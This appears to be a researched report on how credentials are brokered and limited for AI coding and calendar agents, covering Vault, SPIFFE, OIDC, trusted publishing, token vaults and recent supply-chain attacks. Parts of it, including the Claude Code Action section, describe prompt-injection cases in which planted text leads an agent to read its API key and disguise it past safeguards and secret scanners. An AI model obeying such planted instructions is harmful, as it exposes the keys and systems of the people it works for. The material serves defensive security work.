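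Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing credentials, can return a stored credential or create a new one on demand. Its key-value store returns whatever string somebody saved there. Vault can also manage the password of an existing database user, an arrangement HashiCorp calls a static role. According to HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine*, Vault changes that password on a schedule and gives the current one to any program with the right permissions. If Vault changes the password every Saturday, a coding agent that asks on Wednesday gets a password that is four days old, may be shared with other programs and will work for three more days. A thief who copied it on Monday can use it until Saturday without contacting Vault.

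### A database login that exists for one job

Vault's dynamic roles create a new database user for each request. To set one up, an administrator gives Vault its own account on the database, with permission to create and delete other users. She then writes the commands Vault will run to create each user, which determine what that user can do. They might let the coding agent read and change the tables in the test copy of the billing database. She also sets a default and a maximum lifetime, which are one hour and 24 hours in HashiCorp's example.

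The table follows one job with those settings.

| Time | What happens | Database login lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent's software logs in to Vault and receives a one-hour Vault token | No login exists yet |
| 14:10 | The software asks for a database login. Vault checks that the token's policy allows this, creates a user with a random password and returns the login with a lease | 15:10 |
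| 14:50 | The tests are still running, so the software renews both the Vault token and the lease for an hour | 15:50 |
| 15:20 | The tests finish, the software revokes the lease and Vault deletes the user | 15:20 |

A lease is Vault's record of how long a credential is valid and whether its holder can renew it. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that a renewal counts from the time of the request, not from the old expiry, so renewing at 14:50 extends the login to 15:50 instead of 16:10. Vault can grant less time than the software asks for, so the software has to read the reply to find out when the login expires. No renewal can extend the login past its maximum lifetime, which here ends at 14:10 the next day.

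The Vault token has a lease too, and when Vault revokes a token, it also revokes every credential that a program obtained with that token. If the software had renewed only the database login at 14:50, the login would have stopped working at 15:00, when the token expired. If the agent had crashed at 15:20 without revoking anything, Vault would have deleted the user at 15:50.

The lifetime can be much shorter than an hour. An example in HashiCorp's *lease* is a read-only database login that expires after ten minutes.

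Because each job has its own username, an administrator who finds a suspicious query in the database's log can trace it to one job. During an intrusion, she can also use one command to revoke every login that Vault issued for the billing database, without affecting other databases.

#### When the broker fails to delete a credential

Some of the credentials Vault creates don't expire on their own. In one of HashiCorp's examples, Vault creates an AWS user with an ordinary access key, which stops working only when Vault deletes it. If Vault can't reach AWS when the lease runs out, the agent still has a long-lived key. For database users, HashiCorp promises only that they become invalid "within a reasonable time" of the lease expiring.

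For some databases, the administrator can include an expiry time in the commands that create the user. The database then refuses the login after that time, even if Vault never deletes the user. For AWS, temporary credentials from a role are safer than those of a new user because they expire without any action by Vault.

### How a program with no credential proves itself

In the example, the agent's software logged in to Vault at 14:00. If it used a stored password, a thief who copied that password could request new database logins at any time. Workload identity avoids this bootstrap problem by having the platform attest to the program's identity.

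SPIFFE is a set of standards for naming programs and proving those names. A program's SPIFFE ID is an address such as `spiffe://example.org/billing/coding-agent`. The program proves this ID with an SVID, a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the address. Other systems check the SVID against the issuer's public keys. SPIRE, the main software for running SPIFFE, has a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents.

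HashiCorp's *Authenticate to Vault using the SPIFFE auth method with SPIRE* goes through a complete login:

1. The helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is running on. In the walkthrough it uses a token that works only once. For real deployments, HashiCorp recommends evidence from the platform, such as the identity document that AWS signs for each virtual machine.
2. An administrator registers a rule that any program running under a certain user ID on that machine gets a certain SPIFFE ID.
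3. The program asks the helper for an SVID. The helper checks the program's user ID against the rule and returns one.
4. The program presents the SVID to Vault, which verifies it, finds the matching role and returns a one-hour Vault token.

The program never stores a password. HashiCorp's *SPIFFE auth method* explains that Vault can't issue an identity to a program that has not yet authenticated, so Vault cannot do the early steps by itself. According to InfoQ (2026), Vault 1.21 added SPIFFE login, which requires the paid Enterprise edition. A company that runs all its agents on one cloud platform can use that platform's own identities with Vault and may not need SPIFFE.

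#### What workload identity does not prove

The rule in the walkthrough identifies programs only by user ID, so every program that runs under that ID gets the same identity. A coding agent runs test code that strangers may have written, and a malicious test running under the agent's user ID could request an SVID from the helper and log in to Vault as the agent. The company can prevent this by running the tests under a different user ID, or in a separate container that can't reach the helper.

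Even when only the right program can get the SVID, an attacker may be directing that program. Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity proves which process is running but not what it will do next. An agent that has read a planted instruction still passes every check in the walkthrough. Vault's policy limits what the agent can request, which is why HashiCorp treats identity and authorization as separate layers.

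Workload identity also needs a platform that can confirm the machine's identity. Surapani and colleagues list proof of identity outside controlled infrastructure among the open problems for agents. A developer's laptop, or a personal rented server like the one in the METR theft, may have no platform the broker trusts. The developer then has to put an initial secret on the machine. A single-use secret is safer than a permanent one. If a thief used it first, the developer's attempt would fail, which would reveal the theft.

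### Issuing a credential or making the call

A broker can give the agent a short-lived credential, as Vault does, or keep the credential and call the service on the agent's behalf. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes both designs. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual in March 2026. It is not a standard, and by late August no working group had adopted it and Hartman had not posted a second version. The draft was due to expire on 30 September, so it has lapsed unless he has replaced it since.

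| | Broker issues a credential | Broker makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief finds with the agent | A credential that works until it expires | Only the agent's login to the broker |
| Which services it works with | Services that issue short-lived credentials | Any service whose requests the broker can handle |
| Control over each request | Left to the service | The broker can log, inspect or refuse it |
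| Added delay | One exchange for each credential | An extra network hop on every call |
| If the broker fails | Existing credentials work until they expire | Every call fails |

If a broker had made the calls to the language model in the METR theft, the agent would have had no key to reveal. The attacker could still have sent requests through the broker from METR's server. But METR could have capped spending at the broker, and his access would have ended when METR shut the server down.

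Hartman recommends issuing credentials by default and having the broker make the calls when a service doesn't support short-lived credentials. He describes a third method for old services, in which the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules its revocation. He advises against this for anything new, because the key stays valid indefinitely if the revocation fails.

Surapani and colleagues suggest choosing by risk instead. An agent could use a narrow token for low-risk reading, a server or gateway would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments and deletions. For the coding agent, this could mean a read-only token for the repository and a broker that submits the finished branch.

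#### How the proposed broker decides

In Hartman's design, the agent submits a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource and how long it needs access. In his example, the agent requests 60 seconds of access to post a summary in one Slack channel. The agent also gives a reason, but the broker ignores it when deciding whether to grant access, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. The reason goes into the log for investigators.

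The broker approves routine, low-risk requests automatically. It sends unusual ones to a person and, by default, refuses them if nobody answers within five minutes. Destructive actions need approval from someone who confirms their identity with a security key. Each credential comes with a lease that the agent cannot renew, so the agent has to prove its identity again to get a new credential.

Hartman's design calls for credentials that last seconds or minutes, but of those he lists, the AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes and the GitHub credentials last one hour. A broker can revoke a GitHub token early, but AWS has no way to cancel one set of role credentials. To enforce a 60-second limit on AWS, the broker would have to make the calls itself instead of giving the agent credentials.

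The second difficulty is stopping the agent from going around the broker, for example with a key it finds in another program's settings. Hartman recommends network rules that block direct connections between agents and the services the broker covers. But an agent that receives a credential needs a direct connection to use it. The network would have to allow only requests that carry a credential from the broker, and Hartman suggests enforcing this with a checkpoint on outgoing traffic. The checkpoint adds back some of the delay and complexity that issuing credentials was supposed to avoid.

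Hartman gives no test results, so how often the broker would interrupt people and how much it would slow agents down are unknown.

### A broker tested by the people who built it

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of Python and attacked it. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the language model outputs, so the model's judgement provides no protection.

In this design, a person's permission becomes a signed token. When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a new token that is short-lived, grants no more access than the first and works only with the sub-agent's workload identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token. Agents can't remove a token's restrictions because that would require the broker's secret key. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

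For comparison, they wrote a second system based on common practice, in which all the agents share one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. They ran four attacks on both systems:

- planted instructions that make an agent misuse its access
- reuse of a stolen token
- an attempt to gain wider permissions
- a compromised sub-agent

All four attacks succeeded against the shared token, but the broker blocked them. Another 11 attempts to defeat the broker itself also failed. These included forging a token, widening a token's limits, and using a token whose parent the broker had revoked. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.

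They also measured how many of 8,100 possible actions a compromised sub-agent could take in 2,000 random scenarios. It could take all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Issuing each new token took 5.4 microseconds, not counting network trips.

One test did succeed against the broker, in which an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use the victim's token. Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed that attackers can't present the victim's identity, but a malicious test script running under the coding agent's user ID could.

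#### How much the test shows

The results are good evidence that the program enforces its own rules, but much weaker evidence about how well a broker would protect a real company, because the same two people wrote the broker, the attacks and the comparison system.

The average of 1.5 actions is the size of the subtasks in the random scenarios, so larger subtasks would have given a larger number. The 8,100 comes from a comparison system with no limits, so a company that already uses session policies or single-repository tokens would gain less. The test with 200,000 forged tokens is less impressive than it sounds, because any correct signature check rejects random tokens almost every time.

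The broker must have blocked the planted instructions because they required something outside the agent's grant. It would have allowed a harmful instruction that stayed within the grant. The tests used no language model, so they don't show whether agents can finish real tasks with grants this narrow. Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the code, so nobody else can repeat the attacks or try new ones.

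There is little other research to compare it with. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and put only two under identity and credential delegation, both of which propose new methods. The count is slightly too low because each paper could go in only one category. For example, PORTICO, a system that withdraws an agent's permission as soon as a subtask ends, is counted under access control.

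Rashidi also found that researchers usually test their defences against attacks they designed themselves. One group instead collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, meant to stop agents from running dangerous programs, and used software to search for ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. Brokers work differently, so they may fail less often, but an outside team could well find weaknesses that Dantuluri and Sundi missed.

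### Does a broker put too much authority in one place?

A broker that can issue credentials for every service is a more valuable target for an attacker than any single agent. Hartman lists 11 threats and rates only one as critical, a takeover of the component that issues credentials.

In March 2026, attackers inserted code that steals credentials into LiteLLM, a program that thousands of companies use to send requests to different language models. Hartman cites this as a reason to use a broker, because LiteLLM holds long-lived keys for dozens of providers. But LiteLLM keeps keys and makes calls for other programs, much like the brokers he describes, so the attack also shows what can happen when attackers get into a broker.

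A broker holds many keys in one place, but a company without one still has the same keys, spread over settings files, laptops and agents' servers. A company can guard one service more carefully than fifty laptops. If an agent leaks its credential in a log, the credential soon expires, and the key behind it remains in the broker. HashiCorp recommends having Vault change the password of its own database account after setup, so that no person knows it. But that account can still create and delete database users, so anyone who takes over Vault can too.

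Hartman's other protection is to split the broker in two. One part approves requests but has no credentials, and the other issues credentials only for requests the first part has signed. An attacker who takes over the approving part can't read the long-lived keys, but could sign approvals for an agent they control and receive short-lived credentials until somebody notices.

An attacker who takes over the part of the broker that issues credentials can read each long-lived key while it is in use. Hartman accepts this as unavoidable when the broker issues credentials, and he limits the exposure by having the broker erase each key from memory immediately after use. That helps against an attacker who reads the memory only once, but one who stays for a day can collect every key the broker uses that day.

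A company can limit the damage by using several brokers, or by giving the broker a separate account for each database. On a cloud platform, the broker can use its own workload identity instead of stored keys, so an attacker has no key to copy. He could still request credentials while he controls the broker, but he couldn't get new ones once the company shut him out. Hartman also requires logs that the broker can't alter, which would help the company find the credentials the attacker obtained.

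These measures work best when the broker runs on a different machine from the agents. If both run on one laptop, an attacker with administrator access to it would control the agent, the approval rules and the stored keys. This weakens Hartman's argument that one person running an agent on a laptop gets the same protection from the design as a large company.

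## Build pipelines that prove identity in place of storing a secret

Software companies already issue credentials on demand at a large scale in their build pipelines, which are series of automated jobs that test and release code when a developer makes a change. Like a coding agent, a build job runs unattended, often executes code written by strangers (a test suite can pull in hundreds of outside packages), needs access to many of the same services, and stops when its task is done. Companies have used short-lived credentials in pipelines for years, with some serious failures.

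### A token that lasts for one job

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running these jobs. A developer describes the jobs in a workflow, a file in the repository, and GitHub runs each one on a temporary virtual machine or on a machine the developer's company provides. According to GitHub, it creates a new token at the start of every job. This job token is an installation token that works only for the repository containing the workflow. The workflow can limit the token further. For example, the setting `contents: read` lets the job copy the code but not change it.

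The token expires when the job finishes, and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on a company's own. Suppose a test job takes eight minutes and prints its token in the log. A thief who reads the log after the job ends finds an expired token, whereas a one-hour token issued at the start of the job would still work for up to 52 minutes.

Changes that a job makes with its token generally don't start other workflows, which prevents endless loops. So if a coding agent pushes its branch with the job token, the tests that normally run on every push will not start. A developer might fix this by giving the agent her personal access token, which grants much broader access.

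### Exchanging a signed statement for cloud credentials

The job token works only on GitHub. To reach a cloud account, a job used to need a long-lived key stored in the repository's settings. In 2021 GitHub began offering an alternative based on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another by signing a statement about it. When a cloud platform accepts such statements from an outside issuer, this is called federation.

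Suppose the billing software runs on AWS, and a job releases each new version. An administrator first tells AWS to accept statements signed by GitHub. She then creates a role for the release job and attaches a trust rule, which specifies the jobs that may take on the role. Each release then goes through these steps:

1. The workflow includes the setting `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this setting only lets the job request a signed statement.
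2. GitHub signs a statement that gives the job's repository, its branch, the event that triggered it and the person who started it.
3. The job sends the statement to AWS with the name of the role it wants.
4. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's published keys and compares the statement with the trust rule.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

The company stores no AWS key, so a thief who searches its repository settings between releases won't find one. GitHub's statement lasts less than five minutes, according to *No keys attached* (2023), a study of this exchange by Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Google Cloud, Azure and HashiCorp's Vault also accept GitHub's statements, so a job can log in to a credential broker such as Vault without a password.

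### The trust rule and the missing line

The trust rule for the release job could contain this condition, adapted from GitHub's guide for AWS:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-co/billing:ref:refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The `aud` line gives the audience, which is the service that should accept the statement. The `sub` line gives the subject, here the main branch of the billing repository. If the administrator leaves out the `sub` line, any job in any GitHub repository can take on the role. GitHub signs statements for all its customers with the same keys, and a stranger's job can request a statement addressed to AWS. That statement has a genuine signature and the correct audience, so AWS returns credentials.

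| Subject in the trust rule | Jobs that can take on the role |
|---|---|
| None | Any job in any GitHub repository |
| `repo:example-co/billing:*` | Any job in the billing repository, on any branch |
| `repo:example-co/billing:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch |
| `repo:example-co/billing:environment:production` | Jobs that use the `production` environment |

An environment is a named deployment target with its own settings. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that when a job uses an environment, the subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch. The last rule in the table therefore doesn't check the branch, so the company has to restrict branches in the environment's settings.

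To find out how common the missing line was, Datadog collected more than 500 role names from public workflow files and tried to take on each role from an unrelated repository of its own. Some attempts succeeded, although Datadog doesn't say how many. One of the roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service and could read and change the private backup copies of its code.

The British engineers had written both conditions, but they put them in two blocks with the same name. Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud accounts from text files, kept only the second, so the check on the repository disappeared without an error message. The agency fixed the rule within 26 hours of Datadog's report and found no sign in its logs that anyone had exploited the mistake.

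AWS now refuses to create a role that trusts GitHub unless the role's trust rules check the subject. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, it doesn't check existing roles until somebody edits their trust rules, so a role open to all of GitHub since 2022 may still be open.

If a company gives up its GitHub name and a stranger registers it, the stranger can create a repository whose jobs match the company's old trust rule. To prevent this, GitHub adds permanent ID numbers to the token's subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

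### Publishing packages without a stored token

Trusted publishing applies the same exchange to package registries. It replaces the API token that a project used to keep in its pipeline to upload new versions. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish the package. On each release, the workflow presents its signed statement and receives a short-lived token for the upload. PyPI, the Python registry, introduced this in April 2023. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the registries for Ruby, Rust, JavaScript and .NET had adopted it by September 2025.

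The best adoption figures come from PyPI. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that the share of files uploaded through Trusted Publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used it (PyPI, 2025).

Total uploads also grew, from 241,000 files in the first of those months to 377,000 in the second. Files uploaded by other means therefore rose from roughly 217,000 to about 280,000, so trusted publishing has grown quickly but has not yet reduced the use of stored tokens and passwords. If a project adopts trusted publishing but forgets to delete its old token, anyone who steals that token can still publish with it.

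The only adoption figure for npm, the JavaScript package registry, is weak. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked the 27 most-downloaded packages and found that about half used trusted publishing. Commit, which scores packages for safety, may have counted something slightly different, because it dates the feature to 2023, while GitHub (2025), which runs npm, released it in July 2025.

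PyPI has mostly relied on persuasion, but npm has been withdrawing the alternatives:

- In December 2025 npm revoked all its classic tokens, which were long-lived keys. A developer who logs in now gets a session that lasts two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
- Since February 2026, new tokens that can publish packages have lasted at most 90 days, as the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, explains in its advice to maintainers.
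- By the end of July 2026, tokens that skip two-factor authentication could no longer create other tokens or add maintainers. Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), they will also lose the power to publish directly, with a target date of January 2027. They will still be able to propose a release, which a person must approve.

Removing a token's ability to create other tokens probably helps more than the 90-day limit, because a thief can no longer use a leaked token to create a second one that still works after the owner revokes the first.

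The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows the risk of storing an upload token, which works from any computer. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), an API token leaked through a compromised security scanner, and malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, then appeared on PyPI. Under trusted publishing, the attackers would have had to run their own code inside the project's release workflow. That is harder, but by May 2026 attackers had done it to another project.

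### Attacks from inside a running job

Jobs commonly use steps that other people have published, which GitHub calls actions. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used. They moved its existing version labels to the altered code, so jobs that requested an old, trusted version ran the malicious one. The code printed the jobs' secrets in their logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The exposed job tokens stopped working when the jobs ended, but cloud keys from the repositories' settings worked until their owners replaced them. A workflow can avoid this kind of substitution if it identifies an action by the fingerprint of its exact code instead of a version label.

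The 2026 attacks used credentials while the jobs were still running. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries, one of which is downloaded 12.7 million times a week. Its pipeline used trusted publishing and stored no npm token. On 11 May, attackers combined three known weaknesses to run their code in a TanStack job, where it took the job's identity token from the machine's memory. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, records that npm accepted the attackers' uploads through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing connection and that the attackers never changed the publishing workflow.

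The TanStack attack showed that npm's trusted publishing credentials can be exfiltrated, although GitHub had said when it released the feature that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". According to VentureBeat, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, so a ten-minute token would have been almost as useful to them as a permanent one.

The malware was a worm. It searched each machine that installed an infected package for credentials that would let it infect more, and within 48 hours it had spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI. Every malicious TanStack version also carried a valid signed record of where it was built. The records were accurate, since TanStack's own pipeline had built the packages, but they could not show that the code was safe.

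A narrower scope would have reduced the damage. Developers discussing the attack pointed out that a compromised workflow can get publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository, and one TanStack repository was tied to dozens (InfoQ, 2026). Requiring a person to approve each release would probably have stopped the attack. npm's planned restriction applies to stored tokens, so a hijacked workflow that uses trusted publishing could apparently still release a package immediately.

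TanStack has since removed the unsafe workflow settings, cleared its caches and started to specify actions by their fingerprints. It learned of the attack from outside researchers, so prompt revocation depended on them noticing it. According to a Wiz analysis cited by VentureBeat, the worm would erase the user's home folder if the user revoked the stolen tokens before disconnecting the infected machine. Disconnecting the machine first avoids this but leaves the thief with working tokens for a little longer.

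A thief can also use temporary credentials to steal permanent ones. On 28 May, somebody published 14 npm packages that imitated well-known search tools. Microsoft found that they collected AWS credentials, Vault tokens and npm tokens from any machine that installed them, including the temporary credentials that AWS gives to its own servers. The malware then used the AWS credentials to list and read secrets the victim had stored in AWS, across at least 16 regions. A thief with an hour of access can copy a database password that lasts for years. A build role without permission to read stored secrets would have prevented this step.

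In June, another worm, Miasma, reached 73 of Microsoft's own repositories. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that it ran as soon as a developer opened an infected repository in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor, then collected the credentials on the developer's machine. One security company suspects that the attackers got in with credentials that had not been rotated after an earlier breach. Miasma had previously infected more than 90 versions of Red Hat's npm packages by abusing a legitimate publishing workflow, which gave the malicious versions authentic signatures.

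GitHub has responded by changing default settings as well as tokens. InfoQ (2026) reports that a high-impact npm account becomes read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code. GitHub's tool for updating a project's packages now waits until a new version is at least three days old, except for security fixes. This delay gives researchers time to find a malicious release before most projects install it, though it doesn't protect the publisher's credentials.

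### A stored API key in an agent's job

Some companies now run coding agents inside these pipelines. Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent in a GitHub job, where it might review proposed changes or reply to issues. The job needs a credential for the language model, usually a long-lived API key that the company stores in the repository's settings.

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that text in an issue or comment could lead the agent to expose that key. Anthropic had isolated the agent's command-running tool and removed secrets from what it could access. The file-reading tool was not isolated, so it could read the job's settings, which contained the key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, planted instructions made the agent read the key and write it out in a disguised form that got past both the model's safeguards and GitHub's secret scanner.

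Microsoft told Anthropic about the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool from the sensitive files. Microsoft doesn't report any theft that used the flaw, but it did find real attempts to plant instructions for other companies' agents in public repositories. In one, a user disguised the instructions as a feature request to try to get an agent to add malicious code to a documentation page.

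The job token and any temporary cloud credentials would have expired soon after the job, but the exposed API key would have kept working until its owner revoked it. Exchanging a signed statement for a short-lived model token, as Carleton's draft proposes, would shorten the exposure but would not stop the agent from revealing the token. Preventing that would require a broker to make the calls for the agent.

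Microsoft mainly advises that an AI workflow should never combine three abilities: processing text from outsiders, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that answers public bug reports already has to process outsiders' text and communicate externally, so its job should hold as few credentials as possible. Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow and, where the provider allows it, alerts when somebody uses a key from a new address. METR had no such alert, and the theft of its model key went unnoticed for three weeks.

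### How much carries over to coding agents

Developers write a build job's steps before it runs, so their colleagues can see that, for example, a release job uploads one program to one server, and give its role only that permission. To make the job do something else, an attacker has to get his own code into it, as one did at TanStack. A coding agent decides its steps as it goes, partly from text it has just read, so one sentence in an issue can change them. Nobody can review those steps in advance, and a role broad enough for every step an agent might take is much broader than most tasks need.

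The storage and timing parts of the design still work. A company can run each agent task as its own job, with a fresh token, credentials that expire soon after the task, and no stored cloud key. That would remove the long-lived keys that attackers find in old commits and settings files.

The identity statement is less useful for an agent than for a build job. Suppose the company's agent runs twice on the billing repository, once to fix the discount bug and once to correct a spelling mistake. Both statements would contain the same repository, and perhaps the same branch and workflow. The run number would differ, but an administrator can't put a future run's number in a trust rule. Since February 2026, AWS trust rules have been able to check some of the additional fields in GitHub's statements, according to AWS (2026). This can limit which job gets the role, but the two tasks would still get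 the same permissions. To give them different permissions, a broker has to look at the task and attach a narrower session policy.

Agents also make loose trust rules more dangerous. The rule ending in `billing:*`, an example from GitHub's guide, accepts jobs from every branch. If an agent can edit workflow files on its own branch, that rule could give deployment credentials to code no person has reviewed. A rule that accepts only the main branch limits the credentials to reviewed code, provided the agent can't merge its own changes.

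The company could also split the work between two jobs. The agent would run in the first, with a token that can read the repository and submit one branch, and perhaps a login to the test database. After a person approves the change, an ordinary job with fixed steps would publish it. Only this second job would receive the most powerful credentials, which removes the mismatch for them because the job is predictable. However, someone would have to be available to approve each release.

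Coding-agent services differ in how much they limit an agent's access by default. GitHub confines its own agent to one repository and one branch, whereas Ellipsis leaves customers to narrow its agent's token themselves. A job that runs Claude Code Action gets a token for one repository, but the workflow's author can also give the job cloud credentials and publishing tokens. Even the strictest of these limits applies only to code on GitHub. The key in Microsoft's test gave access to Anthropic's service, so limiting the job to one repository would not have protected it.

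## Services that store users' tokens for agents

A build job acts for the company that owns the code, so a signed statement from GitHub is enough to get it a credential. A calendar agent acts for a person and needs her permission to access her calendar. She gives it through OAuth, and the calendar service usually issues a refresh token, which can renew the agent's access for weeks and has to be stored between tasks.

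A token vault is a service that stores users' tokens outside the agent. For each user and each connected service, it keeps the long-lived grant, usually a refresh token. When the agent needs to use one of those services, the vault gives it a short-lived access token for that service. Developers often save the refresh tokens in their own database instead and let the agent use them directly, which Auth0, a login company owned by Okta, calls "brittle, hard to scale, and risky". Auth0 sells a vault, but its basic point is sound, because an agent that never holds a refresh token can't reveal one to an attacker.

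### One request from consent to call

Suppose a user wants an agent in a web application to add meetings to her Google Calendar. Auth0's *Connected Accounts for Token Vault* describes how she gives consent, and Auth0's *Access Token Exchange with Token Vault* describes what happens when the agent needs a token.

1. The application asks Auth0 to connect her Google account and lists the calendar scopes it wants.
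2. Auth0 returns a link, which the application opens in her browser. She signs in to Google and approves the scopes.
3. Google sends the browser back through Auth0, and the application receives a code that works once. It returns the code to Auth0, which checks that the request comes from the device that started the process.
4. Auth0 stores Google's access token and refresh token in the vault.
5. Later, she asks the agent to schedule a meeting. The web page sends her Auth0 access token to the application's server, which checks the signature, issuer, intended service, expiry and scope.
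6. The server sends this token to Auth0 along with its own login and the name of the connection, here Google.
7. Auth0 finds her Google access token in the vault and returns it if it is still valid. If it has expired, Auth0 uses the refresh token to get a new one.
8. The server uses the Google token to create the meeting.

For the next meeting, the process starts at step 5, so she doesn't have to approve anything again.

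The sample reply in Auth0's documentation shows a Google token with 1,377 seconds left, or about 23 minutes. If Google issued it for an hour, it was already 37 minutes old. So a vault may return a token it has held since an earlier task instead of getting a new one just in time.

The sample token also has much more scope than the task needs. Besides narrower scopes for reading and editing events, it includes Google's general calendar scope, which covers sharing and deleting whole calendars. Auth0 lists no field in the exchange request for asking for fewer scopes. Its claim that the agent "gets just enough access to complete the task" therefore seems to depend on the developer choosing narrow scopes in step 1. If the application has one agent that reads the calendar and another that changes it, both would apparently get the same access.

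### The main products

Auth0's vault became generally available in November 2025 as part of a package for AI agents. The package connects to more than 35 applications, according to Auth0 (2025). Amazon's equivalent, AgentCore Identity, is part of its platform for running agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) announced it in October 2025, with storage for refresh tokens. Composio, which connects agents to other companies' software, stores either OAuth tokens or API keys for each user, according to its *Connected Accounts*.

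Microsoft's Entra Agent ID solves a related problem but is not really a vault. It gives each agent its own identity in Microsoft's login service, but these identities have no credentials, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template from which a company creates many agents, and the blueprint requests tokens for all of them. To act for a person, the agent's software receives that person's token from another application and exchanges it, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes. Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026).

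1Password, a password manager company, announced its Credential Broker in June 2026. 1Password's *Credential brokering* (2026) describes a private beta that delivers secrets to GitHub Actions jobs, with support for AI agents planned for later.

The table draws on the makers' own documentation. An asterisk marks a protection that only the maker vouches for.

| Product | What it stores | What the agent receives | Token lifetime | Scope control | Ending access | Status |
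|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 Token Vault | Users' access and refresh tokens | Access token for one service | The service decides | Chosen at consent | Deleting a connection leaves the service's tokens valid | Generally available |
| AgentCore Identity | Access and refresh tokens, API keys, client secrets | Access token, or a stored key | Often 1 to 2 hours, with refresh tokens of about 30 days | Scopes in each request; only the original agent and user can get the token* | Can clear its own refresh token; can't detect revocation at the service | Generally available |
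| Entra Agent ID | Blueprint's credentials | Entra access token | Usually 60 to 90 minutes for Entra tokens | Permissions of the agent and its blueprint | Administrator disables the identity | Generally available; setup wizard in preview |
| 1Password Credential Broker | Secrets for automated jobs | Short-lived credential (planned)* | Until the work ends* | One task* | Automatic expiry* | Private beta, not yet for agents |
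| Composio | OAuth tokens or API keys | Tools that act for the user | The service decides | Chosen at connection | Separate revocation request, where the service accepts one | Available |

Independent tests of these products are rare. One exception, Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), found that agent identities could be given every Azure role tested, including Owner, which allows full control of the resources the role covers. Microsoft blocks agents from some permissions on its other interfaces, though.

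The marked claim about AgentCore Identity comes from AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* and holds only if the vault has the right user. An application can name the user an agent is acting for in its request to AWS's platform. AWS warns customers to let only trusted callers do this and to take the name from the caller's login. Otherwise, someone could presumably enter a colleague's name and have the agent use the colleague's tokens.

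### What a vault cannot change

A vault, like any program that uses OAuth, can request only the scopes that the connected service offers. Google, for example, has no scope that allows creating only one meeting on Thursday. Within those limits, AWS's vault gives developers more control than Auth0's exchange, because each request lists the scopes it needs. The sample code in AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token* requests read-only access to file details in Google Drive for a function named `write_to_google_drive`, so the function couldn't write to Drive.

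The connected service also sets how long a token lasts. If it issues eight-hour tokens, the vault can't shorten them to five minutes. The vault could revoke each token after use, but Composio notes that some services allow revoking only the access token or only the refresh token, and others don't support revoking either.

Some services issue expiring tokens only if a developer turns them on. According to AWS, its vault receives refresh tokens from GitHub only if the developer has enabled token expiry in the GitHub app's settings, and from Slack only if she has enabled token rotation. Otherwise, the services issue tokens that don't expire, and the vault passes them to the agent unchanged.

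Services that offer only API keys are the hardest case. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets. That is plausible for OAuth, where the agent can use an access token instead. But the vault also stores API keys, and AWS's developer toolkit includes a function called `requires_api_key`. If the agent's software sends the key itself, it has to hold a long-term secret, even if only briefly. A broker or gateway has to make the call to avoid this.

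Removing a connection from the vault may not end the access the user granted. When a user disconnects her calendar, Auth0 deletes its copies of Google's tokens but does not tell Google to cancel them. A thief who had copied the refresh token could keep using it until she also withdrew the application's access in her Google account. Composio tells developers to revoke the token before deleting the connection, because after deletion the vault has no token left to revoke.

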